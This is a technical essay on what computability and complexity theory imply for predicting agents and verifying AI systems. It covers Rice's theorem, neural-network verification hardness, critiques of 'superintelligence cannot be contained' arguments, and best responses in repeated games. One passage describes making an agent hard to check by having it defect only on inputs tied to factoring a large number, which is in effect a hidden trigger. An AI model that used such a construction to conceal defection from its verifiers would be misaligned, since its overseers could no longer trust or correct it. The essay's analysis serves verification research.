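### Every memory size at once

The halting problem is decidable for closed devices with finite memory. A single algorithm works for every such device by reading the number of bits from its description and looking for a loop.

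But halting becomes undecidable again if the question is whether a program would finish on some finite computer, however much memory it needs. A program that halts uses only a finite amount of memory, so such a computer exists exactly when the program halts on a Turing machine. No algorithm can decide this for every program, even though each computer considered is finite. Trakhtenbrot's theorem is a related result about logical statements and finite structures.

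Nor does finiteness help a predictor whose forecast reaches the agent, because doing the opposite of a one-bit forecast takes almost no memory.

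## How much computation does prediction take when it is possible in principle?

Running a program to the end always reveals what it does, but a device with 50 bytes of memory can run for more steps than the universe has had time to perform. Computational complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the length n of the question. By convention, a method is fast if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ (polynomial time), and slow if it takes 2ⁿ steps.

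The table lists four classes of problem, each with a prediction task that is typical of it.

| Class | Problems it contains | A typical prediction task |
|---|---|---|
| P | A program can solve them in polynomial time | Does this agent defect on this input within t steps? (t as a row of t marks) |
| NP | Every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time | Does this agent defect on any n-bit input within t steps? (t as a row of t marks) |
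| PSPACE | A program can solve them with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Does this agent defect on this input using at most m squares of memory? (m as a row of m marks) |
| EXPTIME | A program can solve them in at most 2 to the power of some polynomial number of steps | Does this agent defect on this input within t steps? (t in binary) |

In the NP task, an input on which the agent defects proves a "yes", because anyone can check it by running the agent once. Finding such an input may require trying all 2ⁿ possibilities. The opposite question, whether the agent never defects on an n-bit input, belongs to coNP, the class of problems where every "no" has a short proof.

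Each class in the table contains the ones above it. Most researchers believe that P is smaller than NP, but nobody has proved this, or even the weaker claim that P is smaller than PSPACE. P is provably smaller than EXPTIME, for a reason given below.

The four tasks are complete for their classes. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a fast program can translate every other problem in the class into it. A fast method for one complete problem would therefore give a fast method for the whole class. (For P, where every problem already has a fast method, the translation must also use very little memory.)

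### Time limits

We can find out what an agent does within t steps by running it for t steps. Whether this counts as fast depends on how we write t, because running time is measured against the length of the question. If we write t as a row of marks, a limit of a million steps takes a million symbols, so the simulation is not much longer than the question. In binary, a million takes 20 digits, and each further digit doubles the limit. With a limit of 100 binary digits, the simulation could take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second.

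The binary version is in EXPTIME because simulation can solve it in exponential time. It is also EXPTIME-complete, because any problem in EXPTIME can be turned into a question about what a program does within a time limit. Suppose, for example, that a program M solves a problem in 2 to the power n² steps on inputs of length n. For an input x of that length, we can ask whether M answers "yes" within that many steps, and the limit takes only n² + 1 binary digits to write. A fast method for answering such questions would therefore solve every problem in EXPTIME quickly.

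When t is written as a row of marks, simulation is already fast, and completeness concerns whether parallel computing could make prediction much faster. If a parallel computer with a polynomial number of processors could always predict an agent in a number of rounds that grew only like a power of log t, it could speed up every problem in P in the same way. Most researchers doubt that this is possible, but again there is no proof.

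### Memory limits

A predictor can simulate a memory-limited agent until the agent answers or has taken more steps than it has configurations. The step counter takes up about as much memory as the agent does. For a 400-bit device, a predictor with little more than 800 bits is enough, although it might have to run for 10¹²⁰ steps.

Predicting memory-limited agents is complete for PSPACE because each problem in this class has a program M that solves it using a polynomial amount of memory, so we can solve the problem by predicting what M does with that much memory. A fast predictor for all memory-limited agents would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly. Such a predictor might conceivably exist, since nobody has proved that P and PSPACE are different.

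If the agent also receives a stream of inputs, we might ask whether any sequence of inputs would make it defect. There may be far too many sequences to list, but a polynomial amount of memory is still enough to find the answer, as Walter Savitch showed in 1970. To find out whether an agent can get from configuration A to configuration B in at most 2ᵐ moves, his method tries every configuration as a halfway point and checks each half the same way, with a limit of 2ᵐ⁻¹ moves. The checks are nested m deep, and each level stores only a few configurations. For a 400-bit agent, this takes less than 100 kilobytes of memory but could take more than 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps.

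### Agents that outlast the predictor

The diagonal argument also works with a time limit. Suppose `predict(p, x)` returns "C" or "D" for every agent and input, and never takes more than a million steps. Consider this agent:

```
def contrary(p):
    if predict(p, p) == "C":
        return "D"
    return "C"
```

If the extra lines take a thousand steps, this version of Contrary always answers within 1,001,000 steps. When it runs on its own text, it does the opposite of the prediction, so the predictor is wrong about an agent that runs only slightly longer than the predictor. A predictor allowed ten million steps could predict this agent correctly by running it, but would be wrong about a new Contrary that takes 10,001,000 steps.

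A predictor with a fixed limit of a million steps can't read all of a program that is more than a million symbols long. The time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns first proved in 1965, covers limits that grow with the length n of the input. For any reasonable limit t(n), some problem can be solved in somewhat more than t(n) steps, but no program can solve it in t(n) steps. On a Turing machine with several tapes, "somewhat more" means a factor slightly larger than log t(n).

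The proof uses a program that takes a text p of length n, simulates p on p for t(n) steps, and reverses the answer. Any program that always finishes within t(n) steps disagrees with this one about its own text. (Simulation is slower than running p directly, but one can lengthen p with meaningless comments until the simulation has time to finish.)

With a limit of 3ⁿ, the theorem gives a problem that some program can solve in 4ⁿ steps but no program can solve in 3ⁿ. This problem is in EXPTIME but not in P, because 3ⁿ eventually exceeds every polynomial. So no polynomial-time method can answer every question about what an agent does within t steps when t is written in binary. This result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

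The theorem also rules out smaller speedups. Suppose we could predict any run of t steps from the program's code in about √t steps, times a polynomial in the length of the program and its input. We could then solve the same problem in about 2ⁿ steps times a polynomial, which is fewer than 3ⁿ when n is large enough. So no method can predict every agent that much faster than running it.

The argument doesn't apply to a predictor with more resources than the agent. Suppose every agent has a limit of a million steps and returns C if it runs out, and the predictor takes 20 steps to simulate one step of an agent. The predictor can then predict any of these agents in a little over 20 million steps. If an agent runs this predictor on its own source code, planning to do the opposite, it reaches its limit long before the predictor finishes, so it returns C. The predictor simulates the same million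 steps and correctly predicts C.

### Circuits and Rice's theorem

For questions about an agent's behaviour on many inputs, we can compare reading its code with testing it. Complexity theorists usually study this with circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates that turn n input bits into one output bit. We can treat a circuit as an agent that defects when its output is 1. Every behavioural property of circuits is decidable because a circuit has only 2ⁿ inputs to test, so a version of Rice's theorem for circuits has to be about how much computation it takes to decide these properties.

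*Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017) notes that someone who can only test inputs needs on the order of 2ⁿ tests to tell whether a circuit with n input bits ever outputs 1, even if the tests are random, or 2 to the power n/2 on a quantum computer. This is because a circuit that outputs 1 on a single input gives the same results as one that never does until a test hits that input. For someone who can read the circuit, the problem is satisfiability (SAT), which is NP-complete, but nobody has proved that it takes anything like 2ⁿ steps.

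Replacing "undecidable" with "NP-hard" in Rice's theorem doesn't work. (A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP.) For instance, the property "outputs 0 when every input bit is 0" is behavioural and non-trivial, but running the circuit once decides it. Bernd Borchert and Frank Stephan therefore considered only counting properties, which depend on how many inputs make the circuit output 1. Examples are outputting 1 on no inputs, on exactly half of the inputs, and on an odd number of inputs.

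They proved that every non-trivial counting property is at least as hard as every problem in UP, the part of NP where a "yes" has exactly one proof. A non-trivial counting property holds for some counts and not others, so there is a number k for which circuits that output 1 on exactly k inputs have the property and circuits that output 1 on exactly k + 1 inputs lack it, or the reverse. Take a circuit that outputs 1 on at most one input, and add a separate part that outputs 1 on exactly k further inputs. The new circuit outputs 1 on k or k + 1 inputs, so deciding whether it has the property also decides whether the original circuit ever outputs 1.

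Most circuits output 1 on many inputs or on none, but a random procedure by Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani has a reasonable chance of narrowing many such inputs down to one. Hemaspaandra and Rothe report in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* that Borchert and Stephan also used this procedure to show that every non-trivial counting property is hard for NP or coNP if the translation may use randomness.

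Hemaspaandra and Rothe extended the result that uses no randomness from problems with at most one proof to problems where the number of proofs has any fixed limit. They also considered SPP, a class of problems where the number of proofs is a known power of two for "no" and one more than that for "yes". Some non-trivial counting properties are not hard for SPP, unless an unlikely relationship between complexity classes holds. But a property is hard for SPP if a fast program, given any number, can find a larger one that has the property and a larger one that lacks it.

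Similar results hold for automata networks, which are finite machines that update their states in response to one another. A short program can describe a network with an enormous number of configurations. We can ask how these configurations lead to one another, for example whether some configuration leads to itself. According to *Hardness of monadic second-order formulae over succinct graphs* (2023), any such question in a certain logical language is either answerable in constant time, NP-hard or coNP-hard. *Complexity lower bounds for succinct binary structures of bounded clique-width with restrictions* (2026) extends such results to some cases where the network is guaranteed to meet a further condition.

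### Can code reveal what tests cannot?

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proposed a different version of Rice's theorem in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010), a paper on making programs unreadable. An ideal obfuscator would rewrite a program so that it behaved the same way, but having its text was no more useful than being able to test it. They proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program.

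Their proof uses programs with two parts. The first part is a lock, which returns a secret output when it receives a secret password and returns 0 otherwise. The second part takes the text of any program, runs it on the password and returns 1 if the result is the secret output. Someone who has the program's text can give the lock's text to the second part, which returns 1 if the lock is real and 0 if it is a fake that always returns 0. Rewriting the program doesn't hide this difference, because any text that behaves the same way gives the same results. But someone who can only run the program would have to guess the password to tell the real lock from the fake.

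A circuit that contains both parts is too large to be its own input. Barak and colleagues solved this problem by having the second part supply an encrypted password and carry out one gate at a time on encrypted bits, so the reader can run the lock without seeing the password. Their method requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on the assumption that they exist.

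In the same paper, Barak and colleagues conjectured that if a fast randomised algorithm can decide a behavioural property from a circuit's code, another can decide it just by testing the circuit, given the circuit's size. They called this the "scaled-down Rice's theorem". If one-way functions exist, the locks refute a version of the conjecture in which the decider needs to be right only about circuits from a particular collection. They don't refute the original, in which the decider must be right about every circuit, including circuits that merely resemble the locks.

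*Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds* (Chapman and Williams, 2021) describes the original conjecture, now known as the Black-Box Hypothesis, as "still a major open problem". A proof would show that P ≠ NP. If P equaled NP, SAT would be easy for someone with the circuit's code but would still take about 2ⁿ tests without it, which would contradict the hypothesis.

Disproving the hypothesis may be hard too. Impagliazzo and colleagues considered properties that are easy to decide from a circuit's code, even though changing any one of exponentially many outputs of some simple circuit would change whether it has the property. They showed that such a property would lead to much smaller circuits for SAT than anyone knows how to build. They conjecture that the hypothesis is false exactly when SAT is fairly easy.

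Chapman and Williams proved a version of the hypothesis for much weaker readers, such as circuits with a fixed number of layers. These circuits can't determine whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s unless they are enormous. Given any string, we can write a circuit that counts its 1s and then behaves like circuit A if the count is odd and like circuit B if it is even. If A has some behavioural property and B lacks it, a reader that could decide the property could also determine whether the count is odd. These weak readers therefore can't decide any non-trivial behavioural property, including what a circuit outputs on one particular input.

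The impossibility proof doesn't rule out a weaker kind of obfuscation. This kind guarantees only that if two circuits of the same size behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) describe a decade of progress on it, but whether any version can resist quantum computers is still an open question.

### Computational irreducibility

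In his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*, Stephen Wolfram argued that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method of finding out what they will do is much quicker than going through every step. The time hierarchy theorem proves that some programs are like this, but it doesn't identify a natural system that is or show that most complicated-looking systems are. Rice's theorem doesn't show this either, because it isn't about how long a prediction takes.

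Some systems that look complicated have shortcuts. Rule 90 is a row of cells that all update at once, where each cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1, and 0 otherwise. Starting from a single 1, it produces an intricate pattern of nested triangles, but one can work out any cell a million steps later by comparing two binary numbers of at most 20 digits.

Wolfram's best-known candidate for irreducibility is Rule 30, a similar system whose middle column looks random. In 2019 he offered a prize for settling whether computing the nth cell in that column takes at least about n steps. Running Rule 30 for many steps without noticing a shortcut suggests there is no obvious one, but doesn't prove that none exists.

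### Hard problems in practice

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) claims that verifying the safety of an AI system's policy is coNP-complete, even if some error is acceptable, and concludes that checking a powerful system could take longer than the age of the universe. If the claim is right, and P is different from NP, no fast method works for every policy. But a completeness result is about the hardest cases, so it doesn't tell us how long it takes to check any particular policy, and many problems in these classes are manageable in practice.

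Model checking is a way to find out whether a hardware design or program can ever reach a forbidden state. The direct method lists every state the system can reach, which soon becomes impossible. Symbolic model checking represents a set of states by a short description. For example, the set of all 400-bit states with an even number of 1s has 2³⁹⁹ members, but a decision diagram that reads the bits in order and tracks only whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even describes it with 799 decision points.

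The model checker starts with a description of the initial states and computes a description of all the states reachable in one more step. It repeats this until it finds no new states, then checks whether any of the reachable states is forbidden. In 1990, Jerry Burch, Edmund Clarke and colleagues used this method on a pipelined circuit with more than 10²⁰ states, which would take about three million years to list at a million per second.

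The method can fail because the descriptions become too long, as they do for circuits that multiply large numbers, or because the set takes too long to stop growing. A 400-bit counter that keeps adding 1 reaches only one new state per step, so the basic method would need 2⁴⁰⁰ rounds even though each description is short.

SAT solvers look for an input that makes a formula or circuit output 1. A modern solver guesses some of the bits and works out what follows. If it reaches a contradiction, it identifies which guesses caused it and adds a rule forbidding that combination. A rule about ten bits excludes 1/1,024 of all possible inputs, however many other bits there are.

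In 2024, Marijn Heule and Manfred Scheucher used a SAT solver to prove that any 30 points in the plane, with no three in a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. Each of the 4,060 sets of three points runs either clockwise or anticlockwise, so one bit can record the direction of each set. A circuit could take these 4,060 bits and output 1 if they describe 30 points without an empty hexagon. The proof shows that this circuit would never output 1, whereas checking every input would take about 10¹²²² tests.

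The solver succeeded because the geometry allows a few facts to rule out a vast number of arrangements. Someone who wants to make an agent hard to check can avoid this kind of structure. Suppose an agent defects only if its input contains two numbers greater than 1 whose product is a particular 2,048-bit number. Fast tests can show that the number isn't prime, so a reader can be sure that some input makes the agent defect. But if the agent's author produced the number by multiplying two large random primes, no known method could find that input on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

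## Do these theorems show that AI systems cannot be verified?

Several papers argue from computability theory that nobody can verify an advanced AI system, meaning that nobody can prove it has some desired property, such as never doing harm. The best-known argument comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, an article in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. They describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as its input and acts on the world. They then ask whether an algorithm could determine, for every R and D, whether running R on D will harm humans. Their proof that none could uses this program, where `harm_humans` is an operation that does harm in a finite time:

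```
def halt_harm(p, x):
    run(p, x)
    harm_humans()
```

A program can be written to run a Turing machine p on an input x and then carry out a harmful action. Running p harms nobody, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world, so the program does harm if and only if p halts on x. An algorithm that could always predict harm would therefore solve the halting problem.

The proof is correct. It uses the same reduction that showed no algorithm can always tell whether Probe cooperates, with harm in place of cooperation. But its implications for a superintelligent machine are less clear, and checking the hypotheses of Rice's theorem helps explain why.

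Alfonseca and colleagues state Rice's theorem for any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, although it covers only behavioural ones. Doing harm is not strictly behavioural, because it depends on the world as well as on the program's outputs. The command to open a valve may be harmless in one factory and deadly in another. But if the input D describes the whole state of the world, and someone can specify which outputs are harmful in which states, then "never returns a harmful output" is behavioural and clearly non-trivial, so the theorem applies. The theorem rules out only a decider that never errs, and Alfonseca and colleagues accept that a practical method might have an arbitrarily small error rate.

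The remaining hypothesis is that the programs in question are all the programs of a general-purpose language. The result about harm covers all of them, but the conclusion is about one kind of machine. To connect the two, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, and that its language contains an operation that harms humans. This agent can meet both conditions:

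```
def interpreter(p):
    simulate(p)
    return "C"
```

A program that can simulate any program never does harm if it never calls `harm_humans`, even when its language includes that operation. Alfonseca and colleagues set aside formal verification, the field of proving programs correct, partly because superintelligent machines would be written in Turing-complete languages. But ALWAYS_C is easy to verify in any language.

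A question about a single program can still be undecidable. If we fix `halt_harm` and vary its input, no algorithm can determine which inputs lead to harm. The conclusion would therefore hold for a machine that ran arbitrary programs and did harm whenever one of them finished, but it doesn't follow just from a machine's ability to run arbitrary programs.

The following month, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The reply distinguishes between finding a method that works for all programs and finding an answer for one program. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, engineers can choose which programs to build and examine, and they have verified programs as complicated as an operating system. They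 could also design an AI not to run arbitrary subroutines. The reply also points out that a person with pencil and paper can carry out any program, yet we hardly call people unpredictable in principle.

CSER concedes that the consequences of running an AI system may still be very hard to predict in practice, but claims that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. That claim seems too optimistic. The loop in the Collatz conjecture takes a few lines and nobody designed it to be difficult, yet nobody knows whether it always stops. The reply's examples are also programs that people wrote and could understand while writing them. A neural network's behaviour depends on a huge number of parameters that a training process, rather than an engineer, has set.

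### Is it enough for an AI system to halt?

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts that verifying an arbitrary AI model is undecidable, but argues that engineers can build models that are verified from the start. The argument assumes a judge, a program that takes an input and the model's output and returns whether the output is acceptable. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every model whether the judge would accept its output on every input. But engineers can start from a few components that provably satisfy the judge and combine them using operations that provably preserve this property. This gives an infinite collection of models that all satisfy the judge.

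For example, suppose a network must output a number from 0 to 1 as its confidence that a picture shows a cat. Training alone doesn't guarantee a number in this range, but a final step that replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1 does, whatever the rest of the network computes. The same approach works for other judges. The system runs the judge on the model's output and, if the judge rejects it, returns a default output that the judge is known to accept. The default output may not be very useful, and if the judge accepts bad outputs, the system can still return them.

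All this requires the model to finish, because a judge can't assess an output that never comes. A feed-forward network always finishes, since it passes its input through a fixed number of layers. A language model that writes until it produces an end marker might not, so developers limit the length of its answers. An agent that calls the model in a loop also needs a limit on the loop.

Melo and colleagues also claim that guaranteed halting makes other non-trivial properties decidable, including alignment. They make the same claim in the title of the journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, 2025). As a general claim, this is false. Agents like Sleeper always answer, yet no algorithm can decide for every such agent whether it ever defects. If the judge accepts only C, this is exactly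 the question that Melo and colleagues want to answer.

Melo and colleagues' main example, a feed-forward network, works because its inputs also have a fixed length, say L bits, so one can test all 2ᴸ of them. A single step limit for all inputs would also be enough, and the global step counter they suggest for agents would provide one. A guarantee that the agent eventually answers, on histories of any length, would not be enough.

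Halting does make failures easier to find. If the agent and the judge both halt on every input, an algorithm can try the inputs one by one and will eventually find an unacceptable output if one exists.

### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and finite machines

In an unreviewed preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that restricting AI to finite machines doesn't help either. The argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem about first-order logic, the standard logic for statements such as "every object has a successor". A finite structure is a finite collection of objects and the relations between them. Some statements are true in every finite structure but not in every infinite one. An example is "if every object has exactly one successor, and no two objects share a successor, then every object is a successor".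 This is true of any finite collection because n objects have n different successors, which must be all the objects. It is false of the whole numbers because 0 is not a successor.

Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures. The proof turns a Turing machine M into a sentence that describes a record of M running on a blank tape until it halts. The objects in the structure stand for both moments and tape squares. One relation puts them in order, and others specify the machine's state, the head's position and the symbol in each square at each moment. The sentence states that the tape starts blank, that each moment follows from the previous one by M's rules, and that M reaches a halting state. Any finite structure that makes the sentence true is a record of a halting run, so such a structure exists if and only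 if M halts. The negation of the sentence is therefore true in all finite structures if and only if M never halts.

An algorithm can check whether a claim holds in any given finite structure. If a claim about all finite structures is false, an algorithm can find a counterexample by checking larger and larger structures. But no algorithm can confirm every true claim about all finite structures.

Gumbau Mezquita distinguishes checking one fixed finite system, which is decidable, from guaranteeing a safety property across all finite hardware configurations, which is undecidable. Checking a fixed system can still take an extremely large amount of computation. In chess, the preprint's example, every position has a correct move, but there are about 10⁴⁴ positions to search. The checking task is PSPACE-hard in the worst case. This claim depends on safety specifications needing a logic stronger than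 first-order logic, which the preprint asserts without proof.

Verifying a particular computer requires only a guarantee for that computer, which has a finite number of configurations. A manufacturer that wants a guarantee for every computer it will ever sell can set a maximum memory size, which also makes the number of configurations finite. A guarantee that covers every possible memory size is necessary only if there is no maximum. Even then, Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out only a single method for settling all claims, and people can still prove some particular claims, such as that Euclid's algorithm is correct.

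Gumbau Mezquita argues that a guarantee must cover all finite configurations because a self-modifying system might become any of them. But rewriting a program doesn't add memory. If the program is stored in the n bits that it can overwrite, every later version is one of the device's 2ⁿ configurations, so a check of the whole device covers them all. The argument therefore applies only to systems that can keep acquiring memory without limit.

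### Does a property survive self-modification?

The same preprint also has a theorem about self-modification. Suppose a rule turns every program into a next version whose behaviour depends only on the current version's behaviour. Let P be a behavioural property that both LOOP, the program that never answers, and LOOP's next version lack. Suppose also that at least one program with P has a next version without it. The theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program and its next version either both have P or both lack it.

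Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program agrees with its next version about P. This agreement is a behavioural property because it depends only on the program's behaviour, and it is non-trivial because LOOP has it and the program that loses P does not.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can determine whether the next version of a program will have P, even if we know that the present version does. The preprint's own example shows that this doesn't follow. In the example, P is the property of being total (halting on every input), and the next version gives the same answer as the present one on input 0 and runs forever on every other input. No next version is total, so if we know that the present version is total, we also know that the next one isn't. The undecidable question in this example is whether the present version is total.

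The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose P is the property "returns C on input 0", and the next version does on each input n what the present version does on input n + 1. Then P survives exactly when the present version returns C on input 1, and no algorithm can decide this for every program, even among those that return C on input 0.

But engineers can choose the rule as well as the program. If every permitted change provably preserves P, all later versions have P, however much the rest of their behaviour changes. This applies the approach of Melo and colleagues to successive versions of one system. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem doesn't apply to suitably restricted rules, but says that such rules reduce a system's capacity for self-improvement. The preprint's broader claim, that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee, is therefore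 too strong.

### The cost of verifying neural networks

Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, each of which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if the sum is negative. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a given range makes such a network produce an output in a given range. If we know which units output zero, the network reduces to a linear formula and the question is easy to answer, but n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of zero and nonzero outputs.

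The problem is hard because the units can act as logic gates. If x and y are each 0 or 1, a unit that computes x + y − 1 outputs 1 only if both are 1. A network can therefore implement any circuit, so finding an input that leads to a forbidden output is as hard as SAT. (The full proof must also handle inputs between 0 and 1.) The opposite question, whether every input is safe, is coNP-complete.

*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), a preprint, proves that the problem is NP-complete even for networks three units wide whose only input is one number. In the proof, the digits of that number encode a list of true and false values.

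Yao's claim of coNP-completeness, made in an unreviewed preprint, rests on a similar idea. The proof turns a logical formula into a policy that is safe if and only if the formula is true for every combination of values. Yao extends the result to verifiers that tolerate some error, but only if the tolerance is below the smallest error rate that an imperfect policy can have, which means that no errors are allowed. For a policy with 100-bit inputs, all equally likely, that smallest rate is about one in 10³⁰.

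Testing can work if a higher failure rate is tolerable. If a policy fails on more than one input in a million, 4.6 million random tests have about a 99% chance of finding a failure. However, the tests provide little information about failures on inputs that are much more common in use than in testing.

Yao argues that worst-case results matter more for advanced AI because capable systems actively search for unusual situations. Such a system is more likely to meet a worst-case input, one on which it fails, so rare failures do matter more. But coNP-completeness is about worst-case policies, the ones that are hardest to check, and meeting unusual inputs doesn't make a policy harder to check.

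*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026), another unreviewed preprint, combines the known results. Deciding whether a system has a non-trivial alignment property on all inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks and undecidable for architectures that can simulate every Turing machine.

Agarwal's second barrier is that a fast verifier which never approves a misaligned system must reject some aligned ones, because any finite set of tests leaves gaps. The argument applies only to verifiers that rely on testing. Agarwal's example is a classifier that outputs 1 when its input x exceeds a threshold θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Tests cannot distinguish a threshold of 0.04 from one of 0.06 unless an input falls between them. But the verifier in Agarwal's definition receives the system itself, so it could read θ and compare it with 0.05.

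Großmann's 2026 preprint, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, also reports a result by Pascal Bergsträßer and colleagues about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Verifying even simple properties of a simplified kind of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that a program can solve with an exponential amount of memory. Großmann notes that these are worst-case results and don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify.

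### Which results apply to deployed models?

As Agarwal acknowledges, a deployed language model with a fixed context window (the most text it can take in at once) and finite numerical precision is not Turing-complete, so only the NP-hardness result applies to it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and a window of 1,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ ways to fill the window. Nobody could test them all, but because the number is finite, every behavioural property of a single pass through the network is decidable.

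To write an answer, a language model runs the network repeatedly, adding one token each time. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), also a preprint, verifying a single pass through a network four units wide is NP-complete, but networks of this width become Turing-complete if their output can be fed back in without limit. Turing-completeness here requires exact numbers, whose digits can serve as an unlimited tape. A real model rounds its numbers and can use only the text in its window, so however many times it runs, it is a finite-state machine whose state is the content of the window.

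If a model has tools for writing files and reading them back, this external memory can serve as a Turing machine's tape. The whole system is still a finite-state machine if its storage is fixed, but not if the storage can grow whenever the model needs more.

| Set-up | Suitable description | Can one method always decide whether any input leads to a forbidden output? |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, fixed context | Circuit | Yes, but NP-complete |
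| Repeated passes, fixed context | Finite automaton | Yes, but PSPACE-complete |
| Tools and fixed storage | Larger finite automaton | Yes, but PSPACE-complete |
| Tools, growing storage, and a time limit that grows with the input | Clocked machine | No |
| Tools and growing storage, with no time limit | Turing machine | No |

For example, suppose a coding agent with growing storage and no time limit runs any program that a user supplies and sends an email when the program finishes. No algorithm can predict, for every program, whether the agent will send the email. Other facts about the same agent are easy to prove. If the instruction to send the email comes after the run and outside any loop, and the supplied program can't send email itself, the agent will never send more than one email per request.

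## Can a player compute the best reply to an opponent whose program it knows?

People often want to predict an opponent to play well against it. A best response is a strategy that earns at least as much against a given opponent as any other strategy. In the 1980s, several economists asked whether a program could always find one. Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, complained that for some kinds of game it was easy to name at least ten rival definitions of equilibrium, each with a serious argument for it. The second part of the essay, published in 1988, explored what it would take to model rational players as computing machines. David Canning also studied Turing machines as players, beginning in 1988 and publishing the work in 1992.

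Anderlini (1990), in *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*, considered Turing machines that receive all the relevant information as input before playing. He proved that no Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice, even if all the opponents are machines that optimise. In his interpretation, this is because no machine can always decide whether another player is rational.

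The result doesn't hold for every individual game. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best response to either action, so ALWAYS_D never makes a mistake in this sense. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, showed that whether a perfect player exists depends on the game and on what happens when a machine fails to answer.

In Rubinstein's version, each machine receives the text of the other and returns an action. A machine that never halts, or that returns something other than an available action, plays a default action instead. One of his examples is the Battle of the Sexes, in which both players want to choose the same action but disagree about which:

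| | Player 2: a | Player 2: b |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: a** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: b** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Suppose first that both players' default action is b. Player 1 can use a program that obtains its own text, runs the opponent's program on that text and copies the result. If the opponent's program returns an action, the players' actions match. If it never halts, the copying program doesn't either, so both players play b and their actions match again. The copying program is therefore a best response to every opponent.

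Now suppose that player 1's default is a and player 2's is b. Player 2 can use this program:

```
def spoiler(opponent):
    if run(opponent, own_text()) == "b":
        return "a"
    return "b"
```

Spoiler returns a if player 1's program returns b, and b if it returns a. If player 1's program never halts, neither does Spoiler, so by default player 1 plays a and player 2 plays b. The players' actions differ in every case, so no program for player 1 plays a best response to Spoiler.

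A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other. Rubinstein observed that if the two default actions form a Nash equilibrium, each player has a program that always plays a best response, because if a simulation never ends, both players play their defaults. He also gave a game in which player 1's default is never a best response to anything. A program that always played a best response for player 1 would always have to give an answer, so an opponent could run it and choose an action to which that answer is not a best response.

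Rubinstein doubted that these results do much to support the study of bounded rationality. He thought the interesting difficulties come from simpler limits, such as limits on time, machine size and the ability to make observations.

### Playing many rounds

Spoiler works because it can read the player's program. In the repeated games discussed next, the player knows the opponent's program, but the opponent sees only the history of play. The opponent is deterministic and always produces a move.

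If the number of rounds is fixed in advance, a program can compute a best response, as Megiddo and Wigderson (1986) noted in *On Play by Means of Computing Machines*. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the player has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of moves. A program can simulate the opponent's response to each of them and pick the sequence that earns the most. Against tit-for-tat, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the best sequence is to cooperate nine times and then defect, which earns 32, compared with 14 for defecting throughout.

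The player can find a best reply by checking only a small fraction of the possible strategies. The n-round Prisoner's Dilemma has 2^(2ⁿ − 1) strategies, or about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ for ten rounds (Halpern, 2008, *Computer Science and Game Theory*). But two strategies that lead to the same moves against this opponent earn the same amount, so the player needs to check only one of them.

A game with infinitely many rounds has infinitely many sequences, so this search fails. Such a game also needs a way to score an endless series of payoffs. One option is the long-run average payoff per round, which is unaffected by the payoffs in any finite number of rounds. (If the running average never settles, the score is the lowest level it keeps returning to.) Another is to discount later rounds, for example by giving each round 90% of the weight of the one before.

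When players are scored by their long-run average payoff, some opponents have no best response. Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, describe such an opponent for the Prisoner's Dilemma. It defects until the player first defects, in round t, and then cooperates except in rounds whose number is a multiple of t + 1. A player who keeps defecting from round t onwards averages (5t + 1)/(t + 1), which is 3 if t is 1, 4.6 if t is 9 and 4.96 if t is 99. Waiting another round before defecting always raises this average, but a player who never defects averages 0.

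### An opponent that sets an exam

Other opponents have a best response that no program can play. In *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Knoblauch (1994) proved this for average payoffs.

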